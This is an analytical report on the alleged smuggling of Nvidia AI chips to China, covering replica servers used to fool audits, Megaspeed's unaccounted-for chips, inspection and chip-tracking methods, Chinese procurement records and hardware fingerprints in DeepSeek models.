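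Nvidia said it provides no service or support for diverted systems and called the enforcement mechanisms "rigorous and effective", according to Tom's Hardware's *The Super Micro AI accelerator smuggling scandal*. "Effective" is too generous, since the controls allegedly let half a billion dollars' worth of servers through in three weeks. By July, the smuggling investigations had prompted Nvidia to add to its own checks, according to Chen (2026) in *Supermicro smuggling probes reportedly push Nvidia to tighten AI server checks further*.

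### Real servers that did not stay

Smugglers can also pass an inspection with genuine equipment. The Information's *Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling to China Becomes an Industry* describes an electric appliance company in eastern China that ordered 300 servers, each with eight H100s, for $120 million. A chip broker in Malaysia arranged for the company to set up a shell company there that concealed its Chinese parent. The servers reportedly passed an inspection by Nvidia and were then removed.

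This is press reporting that no court has tested, but other accounts describe the same method. Tom's Hardware mentions an accusation that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek used "ghost" data centres in Southeast Asia that passed audits before the chips were moved elsewhere. It also mentions schemes in which people took the chips out of the servers after an inspection and left the rest behind.

Temporary installation takes more work than staging replicas. Three hundred H100 servers need about 3 megawatts to run, so the buyer has to rent a real data centre, or at least a convincing hall, and the chips reach China later. But the buyer can satisfy an inspector who opens the machines and checks every serial number. Replicas need only a warehouse, and the real servers can leave for China straight away, but the deception fails as soon as someone tries to turn a replica on.

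### What each inspection tested

An inspector can check four things: whether the right number of servers is there (presence), whether their markings match the seller's records (labels), whether they work as AI servers (operation), and whether they remain on the site (permanence). The table compares the three inspections on these points.

| Inspection | Presence | Labels | Operation | Permanence |
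|---|---|---|---|---|
| Super Micro's audit, August 2025 | Replicas stood in for the servers | Not stated | No sign that anyone tested it | Not tested; servers allegedly already gone |
| Commerce Department visit, December 2025 | Some of the same replicas | Sun allegedly moved labels and serial numbers onto replicas | No sign that anyone tested it | A later visit can test this, but only if the officer can recognise a replica |
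| Nvidia's inspection of the $120 million order | Real servers | Presumably genuine | Not stated | Not tested; servers reportedly left afterwards |

The presence of servers and the labels on them are the easiest things to check, but also the easiest to fake. A serial number on a sticker does not prove that the matching chip is in the server. An inspector learns more by reading the number from the chip itself, which the software for Nvidia's data centre chips can display once the server is running.

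The unopened boxes were themselves a warning sign. The replicas were in a warehouse in August, and some were in storage again in December. An honest buyer can have servers in storage because a building or grid connection is delayed. But AI chips lose value quickly as new models come out, so a company that keeps buying servers while thousands sit unopened loses money every month. Super Micro could have refused further orders until Company-1 had installed and switched on the servers it already had, which would have required no expertise in spotting fakes.

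### A harder inspection to fool

Inspectors should have no stake in the sale. Chang allegedly arranged for a friendly auditor, which was possible only because someone on the sales side could influence the choice. A seller can prevent this by having its board's audit committee, or an outside body, assign inspectors from a rotating pool and pay them the same whatever they find. Inspectors should also get the serial numbers from the factory, because a buyer who supplies the list can match it to whatever is in the building.

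The inspector should then turn on a random sample of the servers. If every server is a dummy, testing one is enough. If a tenth of a large stock are dummies, testing 20 gives an 88% chance of finding at least one, and testing 44 gives a 99% chance. The sample must be random because a smuggler who can steer the inspector to a particular row needs only one row of real machines to pass. For each server in the sample, the inspector would read the chips' serial numbers from the software, compare them with the factory list, and run a short computing job that an older or cheaper chip could not finish in time.

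Boxed servers are harder to verify, but an inspector can open a box, look for the chips under the lid, and connect the server to a suitable power source. If the warehouse has none, the inspector should record the servers as unverified, and the seller should treat this like a failed inspection when deciding whether to ship more.

Repeat visits can show whether the servers stay on site, provided the buyer does not know the dates in advance. According to The Next Web's *The dummy server and the chip war*, the defendants staged the replicas when Super Micro had scheduled an audit. An unannounced visit would have given them no time to prepare, unless they kept the replicas on display all the time. If a seller has a one-in-six chance of inspecting each site in any given month, a buyer who removes the servers right after the first visit has only about an 11% chance of going a year without another.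 The inspector has to repeat the power-on test at each visit, because counting servers would not reveal whether someone had removed the chips inside.

However, a repeat visit mainly helps by stopping the next shipment, since it does not bring back chips that have already been diverted. It is therefore much more useful against a buyer like Company-1, which ordered for about two years, than against a shell company that places one $120 million order and disappears. With a one-time buyer, the seller would do better to deliver in small batches and inspect each one before sending the next.

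A private seller has no power to enter a foreign data centre, so the buyer would also have to agree to unannounced visits in the contract, and the buyer's landlord would have to consent. Data centres have legitimate reasons to resist such visits, including their other tenants' security. A compromise would be a few hours' notice, which is enough time to arrange an escort but not to install several hundred servers.

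### Inspection by video

A video call costs far less than a flight to Bangkok, so a seller can make one every month. But an inspector is easier to deceive by video than in person. The inspector sees only what the person holding the camera chooses to show, and a server hall in Johor looks much like one in Shenzhen. The operator could also play a recording or film the same rack twice.

A seller can reduce these risks by having the inspector direct the call, naming serial numbers and telling the operator where to point the camera. The operator would film without a break from the street entrance to the rack. The inspector would then make up a code for the operator to type into the server, so that it appeared on the screen with the chips' serial numbers. The code makes an old recording useless, and the continuous shot makes it harder to substitute another building. Someone determined could still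 fake the route or connect the screen to a server elsewhere, so a remote inspection is best used between physical visits.

A scheduled video call that only showed boxes would have done no better than the August audit. Fixed cameras, however, recorded Sun and the other broker at work before the December inspection, though the Justice Department does not say who owned the cameras or when investigators obtained the footage. A seller could require cameras at the loading bay of any large site and have the recordings sent directly to an inspector. The cameras would cover the weeks between visits, when both replicas and real servers have to pass through the door. They would not identify what was in an unmarked box, but footage of a truck taking hundreds of boxes away from a supposedly permanent installation would justify a visit.

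### Whether insiders made this case unusual

Super Micro can reply that ordinary inspections are not designed to stop a co-founder from evading them. Liaw sat on the board and ran business development. An outside smuggler could not have pressed for the removal of a compliance hold or arranged for a friendly auditor. Someone quoted in Fortune (2026) described "a pretty sophisticated scheme" that the compliance function apparently did not detect.

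That defence is partly right. The compliance team noticed enough to stop shipments and order audits, and the alleged interference by Liaw and Chang best explains why the shipments resumed. With different executives, Super Micro's existing checks might well have stopped Company-1 before spring 2025.

Prosecutors have alleged inside help in other cases too. Taiwanese prosecutors have accused an Nvidia manager, two Super Micro managers and a data centre employee in the Keelung case, and U.S. prosecutors allege that Janford's supplier was part of the Tampa scheme. Selling AI servers pays well, and the people who know best how a seller checks its customers often earn money when a customer passes. Seniority may also matter less than it appears. Prosecutors call Chang a general manager in the Taiwan office, while Super Micro describes Chang as a sales manager. A company can plan for the risk of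 inside help by barring sales staff of any rank from lifting a hold, and by telling its independent directors when a held customer brings in a large share of revenue.

Super Micro also had reason to know how transit diversion works. Tom's Hardware, citing Fortune, notes that the company pleaded guilty in 2006 to illegally exporting computer hardware that went to Iran through the United Arab Emirates. Those goods were worth much less, but the route had the same structure as the one through Company-1.

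Insider help also explains little about why the inspections were weak. The Malaysian broker in the $120 million order reportedly passed Nvidia's inspection by using a shell company and real servers, and the public account of that order contains no sign of help from inside Nvidia. A Commerce Department officer conducted the December 2025 inspection, and Liaw and Chang had no authority over how the officer tested the servers. Sun and the other broker still thought replicas with the right stickers were worth trying.

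## Accounting for chips after delivery: the Megaspeed case

An inspector sees only one site on one day, but a large customer may keep servers in several data centres and warehouses, sometimes in more than one country. The seller therefore also has to add up what inspectors find at every site and compare the total with what the customer bought. Nvidia attempted this with Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data centre company, and Bloomberg found that Nvidia's figures were about 50,000 chips short.

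Nobody has proved that those 50,000 chips went to China. Some or all of them may have been in unopened boxes or other buildings, or may have seemed missing only because of errors in the records. In December 2026, however, U.S. prosecutors alleged that a Chinese executive had financed servers for Megaspeed and its customers and coordinated the servers' shipment to China.

### Megaspeed's origins and owners

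Megaspeed began as part of 7Road Holdings, a large Chinese video game company. According to Thairath Online, a Thai news site, the two split five months after the Biden administration imposed its chip controls, so probably in March 2023. 7Road sold its Singapore subsidiary to a British Virgin Islands company that Megaspeed's founder controlled. By November 2025, Megaspeed had imported about 136,000 Nvidia chips worth at least $4.6 billion, according to customs data from Malaysia and Indonesia. More than half were from the Blackwell generation, which includes the B200 and B300.

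The legality of those purchases depended partly on who owned Megaspeed, because the headquarters test required a licence unless the sale by 7Road had really ended Chinese ownership. That is hard to establish when a British Virgin Islands company is involved, because outsiders can learn little about who is behind it. C4ADS (2026), a research group that traces illicit networks, lists Megaspeed as a case of opaque corporate ownership.

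Prosecutors have added to the doubt. *DOJ links Megaspeed to multibillion-dollar Nvidia-chip smuggling scheme* (Farrell, 2026) reports their allegation that "Owner-1", whom they have neither named nor charged, "maintained a leadership role" after stepping down as managing director in November 2023. The headquarters test took effect that same month, which may be a coincidence. A founder's continued influence does not make a Singapore company Chinese, but a seller that checked only the current list of directors would have missed someone who, if the allegation is true, was still helping to run the business.

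Dubitsky (2026), in *Nvidia*, relays a Financial Times report that the Singapore arm of Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, lent money to Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, which pledged its entire business as collateral. Dubitsky is a fierce critic of Nvidia and is repeating someone else's reporting, so this is a lead to follow up. A loan would not make Alibaba the owner, but if it paid for the chips, the purchases would be PRC-linked through their funding. The lender could also end up with the servers if Speedmatrix defaulted, because the reported collateral covers the whole business.

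U.S. officials noticed that Megaspeed was importing more chips than its disclosed data centres seemed able to hold, Tom's Hardware reported. At eight chips and 10 kilowatts per server, 136,000 chips would fill 17,000 servers and draw roughly 170 megawatts before cooling. Few data centre companies could hide a power contract of that size, so a seller could have asked Megaspeed for its contracts and checked them with the landlords.

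### How Bloomberg and Nvidia's figures differ

If Nvidia's figures were 50,000 short of the 136,000 chips imported, Nvidia had accounted for about 86,000, and 37% were missing. At the average import value of about $34,000 per chip, the missing chips would be worth about $1.7 billion.

Bloomberg has described what Nvidia counted in two ways. Ben's Bites' *Sources reveal inconsistencies in Megaspeed's chip inventory* carries Bloomberg's summary of its earlier report that Megaspeed had imported tens of thousands more chips than Nvidia saw when checking Megaspeed's data centres. Stanciuc (2026), in *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*, relays a later Bloomberg report that the count Nvidia gave U.S. officials of chips sold to Megaspeed through hardware partners was 50,000 short.

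If inspectors could not find 50,000 chips, the chips were somewhere other than the sites they visited. If Nvidia's sales count was too low, its partners may have sold more than they reported, or Megaspeed may have bought from someone else. In that case, every chip could still have been in Malaysia. Both counts could also have been too low for separate reasons.

Several innocent explanations would fit a shortfall at the sites. Each is testable.

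| Innocent explanation | What would rule it out |
|---|---|
| The servers were in transit or boxed in a warehouse | Delivery records and warehouse lists that show no such stock, or opened boxes that turn out to hold something else |
| The servers were at sites Nvidia did not visit | A full list of Megaspeed's leases and power contracts, with each landlord confirming what is in the building |
| The customs data ran to a later date than Nvidia's count | A new comparison in which both totals stop on the same day |
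| Nvidia and customs counted different things, or customs counted some chips twice | A match by serial number, chip by chip |

Timing could explain a good part of the gap. Stanciuc reports that Malaysian trade records show Megaspeed importing at least 17,544 GB300 chips in November 2025 alone. If Nvidia finished counting before those chips arrived, and the 136,000 figure includes them, about 32,500 chips would still be unaccounted for.

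Counting errors are plausible too. Nvidia sells the GB300 as a module with one central processor and two AI chips, so one clerk may record a module as one item and another as two. A server that entered Malaysia and later moved to Indonesia could appear in both countries' import data. Errors like these could make the gap much smaller, or larger.

Nvidia itself said the missing hardware was in storage. In December 2025 it told Bloomberg that it had checked additional warehouses holding the hardware, but it did not say how many chips it found there. Without that number, the statement does not show that all the missing chips were accounted for, and a count of sealed boxes would not have shown it either.

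The evidence on other sites is less favourable to Megaspeed. Nvidia told U.S. officials that it had visited eight data centre operators, but two of them told Bloomberg they had no Megaspeed hardware. The servers may have been moved out by then, or Nvidia's list may have contained a mistake. Nvidia declined to comment. If Nvidia had counted chips at either site, the number it accounted for could be lower than 86,000.

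The 50,000 chips are therefore best described as "unaccounted for" rather than "diverted", because nobody has publicly ruled out every explanation in the table. Nvidia could settle most of the question with three lists of serial numbers: the chips its partners sold to Megaspeed, those Megaspeed imported, and those inspectors saw. The records may still come out. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) records the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, telling Nvidia to expect a demand that it preserve all documents on the matter.

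### Sales after the cut-off

Nvidia says it banned all sales and shipments to Megaspeed in June 2025 and has kept the ban in place, except for parts and replacements that the Commerce Department allowed. The 17,544 GB300 chips, worth about $787 million, arrived five months later.

This could have happened in ordinary ways. A server maker may have filled an order it had accepted before June, a reseller with stock may not have known about the ban, or Megaspeed may have bought through another company. In any of these cases, other companies could still supply Megaspeed after Nvidia stopped selling to it. Megaspeed was still an official Nvidia Cloud Partner in November 2026, so a reseller that looked it up would have seen what appeared to be Nvidia's endorsement.

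The server maker in the December indictment had put Megaspeed on a compliance hold by about the end of February 2025, but the Commerce Department did not add Megaspeed and six apparent affiliates in Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand to the Entity List until 23 November 2026 (Stanciuc, 2026, *US blacklists Megaspeed*). For almost 21 months, a seller who screened Megaspeed against the list would have found no match, even though at least one large supplier was refusing to deal with the company.

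Officials disagree about the delay. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that four departments had wanted Megaspeed listed for months but that "commerce has the pen". The Commerce Department denies an Axios report that Bessent confronted Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick about it at the White House. Whatever the reason, a private hold protects only the company that imposes it, because a customer that fails one server maker's checks can try another, and neither seller has to tell the other.

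### The superseding indictment

Prosecutors allege that Megaspeed's associates did not need to change server maker. An indictment unsealed by a federal court in Manhattan on 8 December 2026 charges Shuwei Shao, Yih-Shyan Liaw and Ruei-Tsang Chang with the same three conspiracy counts as the March indictment. In *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed*, Oreskovic (2026) writes that this appears to be the first time U.S. law enforcement has officially linked Megaspeed to chip smuggling.

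According to Inquisitr, the alleged order began after the February 2025 hold. Liaw kept working with Shao to get servers for Megaspeed and its customers in China. Ting-Wei Sun, the broker, told Liaw that Megaspeed was not a customer because it could not pass the server maker's compliance process. Liaw then allegedly asked Sun to have a Japanese company order more than 1,000 servers on Shao's behalf, and said in a text message that the real buyer was Megaspeed. Farrell reports that some of the servers contained Blackwell chips.

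If the text is genuine, it will be hard for Liaw to argue that the Japanese company seemed to be the real customer. Sun, who has pleaded guilty, can also testify about the request. Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and Shao is believed to be in China.

The hold stopped Megaspeed from ordering under its own name, but the next check failed, according to prosecutors. The server maker needed to ask why a Japanese company wanted more than 1,000 servers, who was paying for them and where it would install them. Delivery to a Megaspeed site should have alerted the server maker that the order was connected to the customer on hold.

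An order like this could also create a gap in Nvidia's sales count. The server maker would have recorded a sale to a Japanese company, so the servers would be missing from any list of sales to Megaspeed, even if Megaspeed later imported them into Malaysia under its own name. At eight chips per server, 1,000 servers hold 8,000 chips, about a sixth of the missing 50,000. Public accounts of the indictment do not link the order to the gap.

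Liaw and Shao allegedly stayed in touch after Nvidia put Megaspeed on its no-sell list in June 2025. In July, according to the indictment, Liaw told Shao that the server maker was starting to take orders for Nvidia-equipped servers and asked, "Boss, can you quickly order 256 servers?" Liaw later sent Shao a screenshot of an October 2025 New York Times article about Megaspeed and banned chips, and Shao allegedly replied with a sobbing emoji.

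Prosecutors say Shao used companies under Shao's control to hide that the orders were for Megaspeed and customers in China. The U.S. Department of Justice described some of Megaspeed's customers as having "ties to the Chinese military". Scribner (2026), in *DOJ alleges new Megaspeed ties to Nvidia chip smuggling scheme*, mentions a conglomerate with such ties and puts the combined maximum sentence at 30 years. Such ties could range from a minor supply contract to direct control, so the phrase is not evidence that a military unit used the servers.

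Megaspeed faces no charges and says its business is lawful. Having Chinese customers is consistent with that claim, because renting computing power to them was generally lawful during the period in question. Shipping the servers to China without a licence would be unlawful.

### Nvidia's changing position

In 2025, after the New York Times investigated Megaspeed's purchases, which the newspaper then put at roughly $2 billion, Nvidia denied that its customer had any ties to China, according to Tom's Hardware's *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI*. In mid-November Nvidia told Bloomberg that its inventory checks had found everything where it should be. It also said it had asked the U.S. government whether it needed to stop supplying Megaspeed and had been told no.

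Nvidia now says it voluntarily stopped selling to Megaspeed five months before it made those statements. If the decision was voluntary, the two positions are compatible. But a reader of the November statement would reasonably have concluded that Megaspeed was still a customer in good standing.

Nvidia has also given two reasons for the ban. Its general counsel, Tim Teter, told a White House official on a call in about August 2026 that Nvidia had ended the relationship because of bad publicity around a Megaspeed executive, according to a person familiar with the call. Chief executive Jensen Huang told senators in December that the reason was Megaspeed's resistance to inspections (The News International, *Nvidia cut off Megaspeed after resistance to AI chip inspections, Huang says*, 2026). Huang said Megaspeed would not open some boxes (Forlini, *Jensen Huang says Nvidia blacklisted Megaspeed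 because it wouldn't open some boxes*, 2026).

Huang's version is more troubling for Nvidia. The unopened boxes might or might not have contained the missing chips, so refusing to open them is a much stronger warning sign than bad press. If Megaspeed refused in June, Nvidia needed to explain in November how it knew that everything was in place. Megaspeed may have opened the boxes in the meantime, but Nvidia has not said so publicly.

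Huang had repeatedly said there was no evidence that anyone had diverted chips to China from nearby markets. On 2 December, the day after House lawmakers questioned him in private, Deccan Chronicle's *Jensen Huang Says Nvidia Chips Were Diverted to China, Reversing Denials* (2026) reported that he had reversed this position. The Standard's *US lawmaker says Nvidia chief acknowledged some chips 'diverted' to China* reports that Congressman Gregory Meeks said Huang had acknowledged the diversion under oath. Huang repeated this in public at the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December, saying, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it". Mollman's *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (2026) reports that he still maintained that Nvidia had complied with export controls.

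The admission was about smuggling in general. Huang told lawmakers that Nvidia had not developed evidence of diversion in the Megaspeed case but would "get to the bottom" of the matter. Prosecutors announced their allegations five days after the Senate hearing, and Nvidia replied that it was cooperating with the government.

Oreskovic reports that Huang also argued that Nvidia has little control over diversion because it probably happens at its "customer's customer's customer". That reasonably describes a reseller several sales down the chain, but it fits Megaspeed badly because Nvidia had made the company an official partner and sent people to count its chips.

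Huang's personal relationship with a former Megaspeed executive raises a question about who was overseeing the customer. Inquisitr's *Nvidia general counsel says he told Jensen Huang 'right away' about Megaspeed* (2026) reports that Teter testified that he told Huang about the 2025 block "right away" and that Huang accepted it, while Huang said the news came "quite a bit later". Huang testified that the relationship continued after the block. The Justice Department has said it has no evidence that Huang broke the law, and Nvidia's decision to stop selling suggests that its compliance staff could still act. Even so, a company should require executives to disclose such a relationship and keep them out of decisions about the customer. Nvidia's board has opened an independent investigation.

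### Tracking chips between visits

Nvidia had to send people to Megaspeed's sites because it had no other reliable way to locate the chips. Three methods could make the job easier. A registry would list the chips inspectors should look for, a signal-delay test could locate many of those that are switched on, and random requests to return chips could test whether the buyer still has the rest.

A chip registry would record each controlled chip's serial number, owner and address, and every seller would update the entry when the chip changed hands. Nvidia could then have compared individual chips instead of totals, which would have removed most of the doubt about timing and double counting. A registry might also have exposed the alleged Japanese order, because an inspector at a Megaspeed site would have found servers registered to someone else.

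A registry is accurate only if people report honestly. A smuggler who sells chips to Shanghai will not record the sale, so the registry will still list them at an address in Johor. A replica with a genuine sticker, like those in the Super Micro case, would also match the registry. The entries therefore still have to be checked. Customers will also want the registry kept confidential, since it would show competitors how much computing power each of them owns.

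**Location verification by signal delay** works because no signal travels faster than light. A trusted computer at a known place sends a random number to the chip over the internet. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back, and the computer times the exchange. Light covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If a computer in Singapore receives the reply within five milliseconds, the signal travelled at most 1,500 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 750 kilometres. Shanghai is about 3,800 kilometres from Singapore, so an exchange with a chip there would take at least about 25 milliseconds.

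A fast answer is good evidence that the chip is nearby, but a slow answer is much weaker evidence that it is far away, because a congested network or an indirect cable route also adds delay. The method gives a radius, so it can distinguish Malaysia from Shanghai but cannot identify a building. It works poorly where permitted and forbidden places are close together, as with Hong Kong and its neighbours. It also depends on the secret key staying inside the chip, and it does not show who is using the chip remotely.

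A chip in a box cannot respond to the test. For Megaspeed, the test might have confirmed most of the running servers in a day, leaving inspectors to look for those that did not respond. Inspectors would still have had to visit to check the boxes Megaspeed would not open.

**Random return requests** work for both boxed and running chips. The seller or BIS picks serial numbers at random and requires the buyer to hand over those chips, or the servers that contain them, to an inspector within a few days. If 37% of a customer's chips were really gone, ten requests would have a 99% chance of including at least one missing chip. If only 1% were gone, the seller or BIS would need about 300 requests for a 95% chance.

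An honest customer may have to shut down a working server to remove a chip. The checker can reduce this burden by accepting an on-site inspection or lending a replacement. A returned chip proves that the buyer could produce it by the deadline, but not where it was the week before, so a long deadline weakens the test. Buyers will also have valid reasons for not producing a chip, such as having sent it back for repair after it failed, and the seller needs repair records to check them. Nvidia could already apply a version of this test to Megaspeed by requiring it to return a faulty part, and reading the part's serial number, before sending a replacement.

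### The Chip Security Act

U.S. sellers have no general legal duty to build location checks into their chips, but the Chip Security Act would create one. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the bill in May 2025, and a bipartisan group introduced a House version that month. As introduced, it would give the Commerce Department 180 days after enactment to require location verification on controlled chips before anyone exports, reexports or transfers them abroad. Licence holders would also have to tell BIS promptly if they had credible information that a chip was somewhere other than its declared location, had gone to a different user, or showed signs of tampering.

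The reporting duty might have made more difference in the Megaspeed case than the technology. A company that learned of missing chips would have to tell BIS, which could then warn other sellers or stop their shipments. But a seller could still dispute what counts as credible information. For example, a customer's refusal to open boxes is suspicious but does not show where the chips are.

The location requirement would mainly affect future shipments. It would help locate chips that Megaspeed had already imported only if Nvidia could add the feature through a software update and Megaspeed installed it. The bill had apparently not become law by early December 2026. If Congress does not pass it before the session ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

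## Who received the chips in China and what part the state played

Chinese public bodies usually publish their tenders, and some have recorded purchases of AI chips that need a U.S. licence. The buyers are universities, research institutes and military units, which a seller in California or Taiwan would be unlikely to find named on an end-user certificate. Most of the purchases are small. Private companies rarely publish tenders, so the evidence about them comes from loan documents, anonymous sources and traces that chips leave in finished AI models.

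### Universities, institutes and the military

C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* covers contracts from 1 July 2025 to 15 January 2026. It counts at least 56 restricted U.S.-designed chips, worth about 11.9 million yuan ($1.7 million), that universities and research institutes obtained in that period. C4ADS (2026) counted only chips that a document explicitly named, so the total would exclude any in an order for an unspecified "AI server". Buyers often included the chips in large orders for many products, and the suppliers were often regional resellers with no established licence to sell Nvidia products.

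The four examples C4ADS published differ in the equipment involved and in how far the purchase had gone. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state-owned institute under the industry ministry, awarded a contract for four A100s for a communications management platform. Shanghai Maritime University wanted two A800s and ten gaming cards for remote control of a container terminal, but had not yet chosen a supplier. Peking University's health science centre awarded a contract for a medical AI platform, where C4ADS's concern is an export-controlled network switch. Minzu University of China bought a facial recognition server for "smart classrooms", for which C4ADS names no chip.

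The four A100s are therefore the only named AI chips in an awarded contract. C4ADS also concludes that buyers obscured ties to military and intelligence bodies, but the ties in these examples are indirect. For instance, Shanghai Maritime University has supplied a ship design institute that belongs to a state-owned defence manufacturer.

The Reuters report *PLA-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show* (Baptista, 2026) drew on 26 procurement and corporate records from 2026 and found buyers with closer military ties. Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an, which does research on military aircraft, missiles and satellites, has been on the Entity List since 2001. In October 2026 it bought two H200s for its management school from a little-known supplier, Shaanxi Bosuan Network Technology. It also signed five contracts that year to rent computing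 power from Chinese companies, including one for at least 24 A100s to run structural and fluid-dynamics simulations. Engineers use such simulations for bridges as well as missiles, so the stated purpose does not show whether the work was military.

In March 2026 Baptista reported that four Chinese universities had bought Super Micro servers with restricted chips over the previous year. Two of them, Beihang University and the Harbin Institute of Technology, belong to the "Seven Sons of National Defense", a group of defence-focused universities that also includes Northwestern Polytechnical. Beihang bought a workstation with four A100s, and Harbin bought a system with eight. Two other universities issued tenders for similar machines, but it was unclear whether they had bought any. Super Micro declined to comment on the documents.

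The story appeared a week after prosecutors announced the charges against Super Micro's co-founder, but it does not link the universities' servers to that case. A link looks unlikely for Beihang and Harbin because they bought A100s, while prosecutors in the New York case describe newer H200 and B200 chips.

CNN counted at least six blacklisted universities that had reported buying restricted Nvidia chips, according to Political Wire's *Blacklisted Chinese Universities Procured Nvidia Chips* (2026). CNN's list may overlap with Reuters's, so adding the two totals could count some buyers twice.

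The largest study, Costello's *How the PLA Continued Procuring Nvidia AI Chips After U.S. Export Controls* (2026), covers chip buying by the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's military. Costello analysed more than 3,800 records for WireScreen, which sells data on Chinese businesses, and traced 374 organisations involved in the buying, including military units, defence universities, state-owned enterprises and shell companies. The New York Times' *Chinese Military Sought Nvidia Chips for Years, Report Says* (2026) reports that military units sought Nvidia chips more than 500 times, by name or by technical specification. In January 2024, for example, a cyber unit in Beijing sought four A100 servers that could run hashcat, a password-cracking program.

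Costello told the newspaper that the records proved "directly and irrefutably" that the PLA was equipping itself with American technology. That overstates the evidence, because the records include suppliers' agreements to deliver but no final deliveries. Nvidia replied that advanced AI systems typically need 100,000 chips or more, far more than the military had requested, and that China has enough domestic chips for all its military uses. The point about numbers is fair for training the largest models but has little bearing on cracking passwords, for which the unit in Beijing asked for only four servers.

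All these purchases are much smaller than the diversions in the criminal cases. The 56 chips in C4ADS's count were worth about 0.3% as much as the $510 million in servers that the Super Micro defendants allegedly diverted in a few weeks. Most of the diverted chips must have gone to buyers who do not appear in these records, and those buyers were probably companies.

### What a procurement notice proves

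A tender is good evidence of demand for the chips but not of supply. Bloomberg, for example, found at least seven universities that support China's armed forces seeking access to H200s. An award notice is stronger evidence because it names a supplier and a price, and because Chinese law, according to Baptista, requires public buyers to verify that a supplier can fulfil an order before they announce the winner.

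Even so, deals can fall through. After the United States tightened its controls in 2022 and 2023, the Jiangnan Institute of Computing Technology, a military research body, failed to complete some purchases of American AI technology and had to reissue the tenders in another form. A reader would want an acceptance record, proof of payment or a serial number to be confident of delivery.

Loan documents can supply the serial number, as did the Shanghai filings that led reporters to Gigabyte's GB300 rack. *Nvidia Blackwell chips pledged for $14M loan at Huang-linked site* (Stan, 2026) reports that a company called Shanghai Shuoyao pledged the rack to a bank, and that Bloomberg looked up its serial number in a public warranty database. (The Huang in the title is Alice Huang, Megaspeed's founder, not Nvidia's chief executive.) A second company, Shanghai Kezhan, listed the GB200 server and 32 servers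 with H200 chips at the same site. These filings are better evidence that chips reached China than a university's award notice, because a lender has a financial reason to check that its collateral exists.

None of these documents shows how the chips got to China. Knowing the chip model helps, because some models were once legal to export there. The table checks this for four purchases from 2026 that Reuters found. Dollar prices use the exchange rate in the Reuters report.

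| Chip | Buyer and quantity | Price per chip | Possible lawful export |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | Wuhan University of Technology, four | 86,000 yuan ($12,000) | Before October 2022 |
| A800, a slower-linked A100 made for China | Beihang University, four | 122,000 yuan ($17,000) | Before 17 November 2023 |
| H100 | Shenzhen University, three | 257,000 yuan ($36,000) | Very unlikely; Nvidia had barely begun shipping it when the October 2022 rule took effect |
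| H200 | Northwestern Polytechnical University, two | 437,000 yuan ($61,500) | Only under a licence, probably to another Chinese buyer |

When Reuters found restricted chips in Chinese tenders in 2024, Nvidia said that the products had been widely available before the restrictions and that the tenders did not show that any partner had broken the rules. Old stock remains a plausible explanation for A100s, but newer chips such as H100s are much harder to explain that way. WireScreen found H100s in contracts that Tsinghua University awarded between November 2025 and May 2026.

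It is harder to tell whether an H200 was smuggled into China. BIS normally refuses licences for Entity List institutions such as Northwestern Polytechnical, but another Chinese company could have imported the two chips under the January 2026 policy and resold them.

In January, the university's cybersecurity school also awarded two contracts to rent servers with eight H200s each. Reuters knew of no confirmed H200 sales to China as late as 27 March, so those chips were probably either smuggled or outside China. The records gave little information about the servers' location. If they were in Malaysia, for example, the university used American chips without anyone bringing them into China.

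These notices name suppliers that have offered restricted chips to Chinese public buyers, so a server maker could check them for its customers and for those customers' owners and trading partners. A match would justify asking where the supplier gets its stock. Finding no match would mean little, since the company selling to a university may be several resales away from the company that bought the servers abroad.

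### DeepSeek and the Blackwell chips

The best-known allegation against a Chinese AI company concerns DeepSeek. In December 2025 The Information's *DeepSeek is Using Banned Nvidia Chips in Race to Build Next Model* cited six unnamed people who said DeepSeek was developing its next major model on several thousand smuggled Blackwell chips. Smugglers allegedly installed the chips in data centres in countries that were allowed to buy them, dismantled the servers after the installations had passed inspection by server equipment companies, and brought the equipment into China in pieces, according to Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025).

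Having six sources makes the claim stronger than having one, but readers cannot tell how many of them saw the chips and how many heard about them from others. Nvidia said it had seen no substantiation of "phantom datacenters" built to deceive it and had received no tips about them. "While such smuggling seems far-fetched, we pursue any tip we receive," it added, as quoted in Stocktwits' *Nvidia Denies Claims Of DeepSeek Using Banned Blackwell AI Chips*. Nvidia did not rule out that DeepSeek had obtained Blackwell chips in some other way.

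Technical evidence on that question came in November 2026. A developer starts training a model by filling it with random numbers, and the exact pattern depends partly on the chip that generates them. In *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*, Unemployment Labs recovered traces of those numbers from published models and searched for the hardware that would reproduce them. Of two models DeepSeek released in April 2026, DeepSeek-V4-Flash matched the B200 or B300, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro matched the GB200 or GB300. The earlier DeepSeek-V3 matched Nvidia's older Hopper generation, consistent with DeepSeek's statement that it had used 2,048 H800s.

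The method gave the right answer for all 24 models whose hardware the developers had disclosed. The researchers scored each match in sigma, which measures how unlikely it is to occur by chance. They calculated that chance alone could produce a score of about 8, while the best scores for the six Blackwell models ranged from 49 to 1,385. DeepSeek therefore very likely had access to Blackwell chips. It is reasonable to infer that it used them for all of training, but the starting numbers alone cannot prove this.

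The researchers estimate that DeepSeek needed 1,000 to 1,500 chips to train V4-Flash and 2,000 to 2,500 to train V4-Pro, which fits the "several thousand" reported by The Information. But chips leave the same trace whether they are in China or abroad, so the method cannot distinguish smuggled chips from rented ones. Renting was a realistic option. The researchers cite a Wall Street Journal report that about 36,000 Blackwell chips were being installed in Malaysia for ByteDance, another Chinese company. Such arrangements were generally lawful before 19 November 2026.

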